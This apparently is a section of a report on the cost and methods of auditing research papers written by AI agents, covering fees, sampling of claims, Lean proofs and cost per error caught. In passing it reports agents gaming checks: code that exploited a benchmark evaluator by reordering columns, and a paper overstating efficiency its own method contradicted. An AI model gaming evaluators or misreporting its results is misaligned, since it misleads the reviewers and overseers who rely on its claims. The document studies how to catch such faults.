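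The ratio also depends on the agent. Across 105 of the submissions, the median run lasted 19.5 hours for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 2.9 hours for GPT-5.6-Sol. Judging for 28 minutes adds about 2% to the DeepSeek run and 16% to the GPT run. As agents get faster, checking takes up a larger share of the total time, even if it takes no longer than before.

### Prices per paper

*FactReview* (2026) describes a system that checks a paper's claims against evidence and runs the code where it can. The system's fees are a rough guide to the price of a code audit. *PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the fees for a system that reruns social science papers and rates how well their results reproduce. The table adds prices from earlier sections.

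| Check | System and date | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | GPT-4o-mini with ordinary code, 2025 | About $0.02 |
| References | RefVerifier, 2026 | About 11 minutes of running time |
| AI review | Gemini 3 Flash, March 2026 | $0.004 |
| AI review | Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | $0.40 |
| AI review | Refine.ink, June 2026 | About $50 |
| Claims and code | *FactReview*, April 2026 | $3.20, of which $0.54 is for analysing code and coordinating runs |
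| Claims and code, with a completed experiment | *FactReview*, April 2026 | $14.40 |
| Re-execution, social science | PaperRepro with GPT-4o, 2026 | $1.93 |
| Reproduction, machine learning | Four agents in RECLAIM, 2026 | $12.21 |
| Human reproduction, social science | 110 papers, 2024 | About three researchers |

The RECLAIM figure covers the agents' costs but not the grader's, and GPU time makes up 78% of it. The figure is low because the agents gave up early. Salunkhe and colleagues estimate that the experiments need an average of about 11.5 GPU-hours per paper, which would cost $23. Because most attempts failed, the cost per confirmed reproduction was $66.

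An agent that costs little per paper can cost a lot per correct rating. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the cheapest agent cost $1.20 per paper but rated only 10.7% of papers correctly, or about $11 per correct rating. PaperRepro rated 44.6% correctly, at about $4.30 per correct rating. On a corrected version of the benchmark, PaperRepro rated 50.9% correctly, only 5.4 percentage points above the 45.5% that calling every paper fully reproducible would get for free. A newer model than GPT-4o would probably do better.

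Human effort is harder to estimate. Zhang and colleagues cite a project in which 347 researchers reproduced 110 social science papers, and another that took more than five years to replicate 100 psychology studies. They also timed one expert, who took about an hour to assess a figure from a *Nature* article, while PaperRepro took about 15 minutes.

Expert time can be hard to get at any price. *FARS* (2026) selected 88 people to review 166 machine-written papers, but only 55 submitted a review. They wrote 282 valid reviews, but 26 papers received none. Three reviews were about the wrong paper.

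### A criterion for auditable research

In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose calling an agent's research auditable only if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them. The reviewers could use only the agent's output, a structured record linking claims to evidence, and the cited sources. Research would not qualify if reviewers had to rerun experiments or reconstruct the agent's reasoning from its logs.

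Rasheed and colleagues give the example of an AI Scientist paper that claimed its method made training more efficient, although the method used 23% more computation and took 18% longer. Independent evaluators spent hours going through the code and logs to work out what the agent had done. Rasheed and colleagues compare this to the effort of doing the original research.

One proposed measure of audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs per claim. At one minute each, checking the roughly 147 numbers in a typical paper in *Into the Unknown* would take nearly two and a half hours, almost as long as GPT-5.6-Sol's median run. If auditability is judged by comparing checking time with the agent's run time, the same paper would be more auditable if a slower agent had written it. The comparison also treats an expert's hour and an agent's hour as equal, though they rarely cost the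 same.

The main objection is that some claims can be tested only by running something again. Meng and colleagues describe a paper that set out its own evaluation protocol, compared its method with a baseline and drew reasonable conclusions. When they ran the submitted code through the benchmark's official evaluator, it crashed without producing a valid solution. Another paper's score of 0.697 was reproducible, but its code had exploited a gap in the evaluator by reordering a table's columns differently in each block and then restoring their original names. Finding that fault required reading the code as well as running it.

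Rerunning can still take little computing compared with the original work. If an agent made 40 runs of equal length and the main claim rests on two, the auditor repeats 5% of the computing. If the claim rests on a single long training run, the check takes as much computing as the run itself. Calling such research unauditable seems too strict. A more practical rule would require tracing for every claim, which takes little work, and reruns only for claims that the paper's conclusion depends on.

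### Formal proof

Mathematics comes closest to meeting the criterion. Lean, a proof assistant, checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. An agent may search for a proof for days, but Lean can usually check the finished proof much faster, and nobody has to trust the agent.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that results without formal proofs could contain errors. The manuscripts without formal proofs need ordinary refereeing, in which a mathematician follows the whole argument.

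Even with a Lean proof, someone has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If a manuscript claims that a − b is never negative and the agent states this in Lean using natural numbers, Lean will accept a one-line proof because no natural number is negative. That proof doesn't establish the manuscript's claim. The reader also has to check that the proof adds no assumptions, and Lean can list the ones it uses.

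This takes much less time than refereeing, but at an hour per statement, 722 statements would still take one person about 18 working weeks.

Formal proof can't replace an audit of experiments. Lean could confirm that the average of three accuracies is 80.6%, but not that anyone ran the three experiments.

### How many claims to sample

An auditor who can't check every claim can check a random sample. If a share $b$ of the claims is bad, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen claims include at least one bad one is

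$$1-(1-b)^n.$$

If 5% of claims are wrong, checking 59 gives a just over 95% chance of finding at least one error. The table shows the sample size for other error rates and the expert time needed at ten minutes per claim. That is close to the 9.5 minutes per criticism that scientists averaged when they judged reviews of Nature-family papers.

| Share of bad claims | Claims needed for a 95% chance | Expert time |
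|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 2.3 hours |
| 10% | 29 | 4.8 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 9.8 hours |
| 2% | 149 | 25 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |

An auditor who recognises only 80% of the bad claims they check needs to check 74 claims instead of 59. The number is a little lower for a single paper because the sample covers much of it. If seven of a paper's 147 numbers are bad, checking 51 is enough for an auditor who recognises every bad one.

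The formula assumes each claim is an independent draw, but bad claims tend to cluster. In FabScore's audit of 30 MLR-Agent papers, 50.9% of the claims were mismatched, yet half of the papers had no mismatches. If the papers had similar numbers of claims, nearly every claim in the other half must have been mismatched.

Suppose 5% of the claims in a large batch of papers are bad, and all the bad claims are in 10% of the papers, where they make up half the claims. Checking one claim from each of 60 papers gives a 95% chance of finding a bad one. Checking ten claims from each of six papers gives only a 47% chance, because the auditor will often pick six sound papers.

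Checking one claim per paper takes a lot of time, though, because the auditor has to get to know each new paper and its files. The assumptions in the next table are 30 minutes to get to know each paper, five minutes to check each claim, and 16 hours in total.

| Claims checked per paper | Papers covered | Chance of meeting a bad claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 75% |
| 2 | 24 | 85% |
| 3 | 21 | 85% |
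| 5 | 17 | 82% |
| 10 | 12 | 72% |

Two or three claims per paper work best here. They should come from different tables, since one faulty function can make a whole table wrong. The auditor should choose them with a random-number generator after the agent has handed in its files.

### Cost per error caught

A sample estimates how bad the work is, while automated checks are a cheaper way to find particular errors. To compare them, an auditor needs to include the time that people spend on false alarms. If a check costs $F$ per paper and finds $E$ real errors in it, and settling one alarm costs $A$, then

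$$\text{cost per error} = \frac{F}{E} + \frac{A}{\text{precision}}.$$

If an expert costs $60 an hour and needs ten minutes per alarm, $A$ is $10. Litvak reports each AI reviewer's fee per planted error and number of comments. The last column counts every comment that didn't match a planted error as a false alarm.

| AI reviewer | Fee per error | Comments per error | Cost per error, with expert time |
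|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | $0.077 | 4.4 | $44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.007 | 4.8 | $48 |
| Refine.ink | $8.77 | 5.4 | $62 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | $0.042 | 7.2 | $72 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | $0.045 | 10.7 | $107 |

Refine.ink's fee per error is about 200 times GPT-5.5's, but it is slightly cheaper overall because it made fewer comments. The figures in the last column are upper limits because some unmatched comments probably identify real faults in the original papers.

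Code audits look cheaper. If each FabScore audit cost the $3.20 that FactReview charges, the 142 confirmed mismatches that Claude Code found in 30 papers would cost about $11 each, nearly all of it for expert time. Codex found almost twice as many, which would cost about $13 each. But these papers contained many errors. At the rate FabScore found in the FARS papers, roughly five mismatches in 30 papers, the audit fees alone would be about $18 per mismatch.

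When checking references, the choice of checker matters more than its price. In a bibliography of 50 references with one fake, the two-stage checker in Kim and colleagues' test would raise about three alarms, and GPT-5.1 with database searches would raise about 24. If each alarm takes three minutes to check, finding the fake takes about eight minutes with the two-stage checker and more than an hour with GPT-5.1.

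Rerunning is the most expensive check per error found. In the corrected version of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, 22 of the 112 papers have irreproducible findings. At its measured rates, PaperRepro would correctly flag about 19 of them and wrongly flag about 30 other papers. If an expert needs an hour to check each flagged paper, finding each irreproducible paper costs about $168, of which $12 is fees.

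The cheapest order is therefore to start with arithmetic and reference lookups, then audit the code, then use AI review, and finally do reruns. But an error in the main result matters more than ten wrong settings in an appendix, so the auditor should reserve money and time for the main claim. Here is one way to spend eight expert hours and $50 on a machine-learning paper with code and logs.

| Step | Money | Expert time |
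|---|---|---|
| Check the arithmetic and references, and settle the alarms | Under $1 | 45 minutes |
| Have a coding agent compare the paper with its code, and confirm its alarms | About $3 | 1.5 hours |
| Trace the main result by hand to the raw data | None | 1 hour |
| Rerun the cheapest experiment that supports the main result | About $23 | 1 hour |
| Check 15 other claims at random | None | 2.5 hours |
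| Reserve for disputed alarms or a control experiment | About $23 | 1.25 hours |

This plan leaves out AI review because reading 20 to 70 comments would take most of the expert's day. AI review becomes worthwhile if the code is missing, or if the auditor limits the reviewer to its five most serious points. The random sample is small, so even if all 15 claims are sound, the auditor can rule out only a bad-claim rate above about 18%. If the code audit shows that the main result is hard-coded, the auditor can stop and keep the rest of the budget for the next paper.
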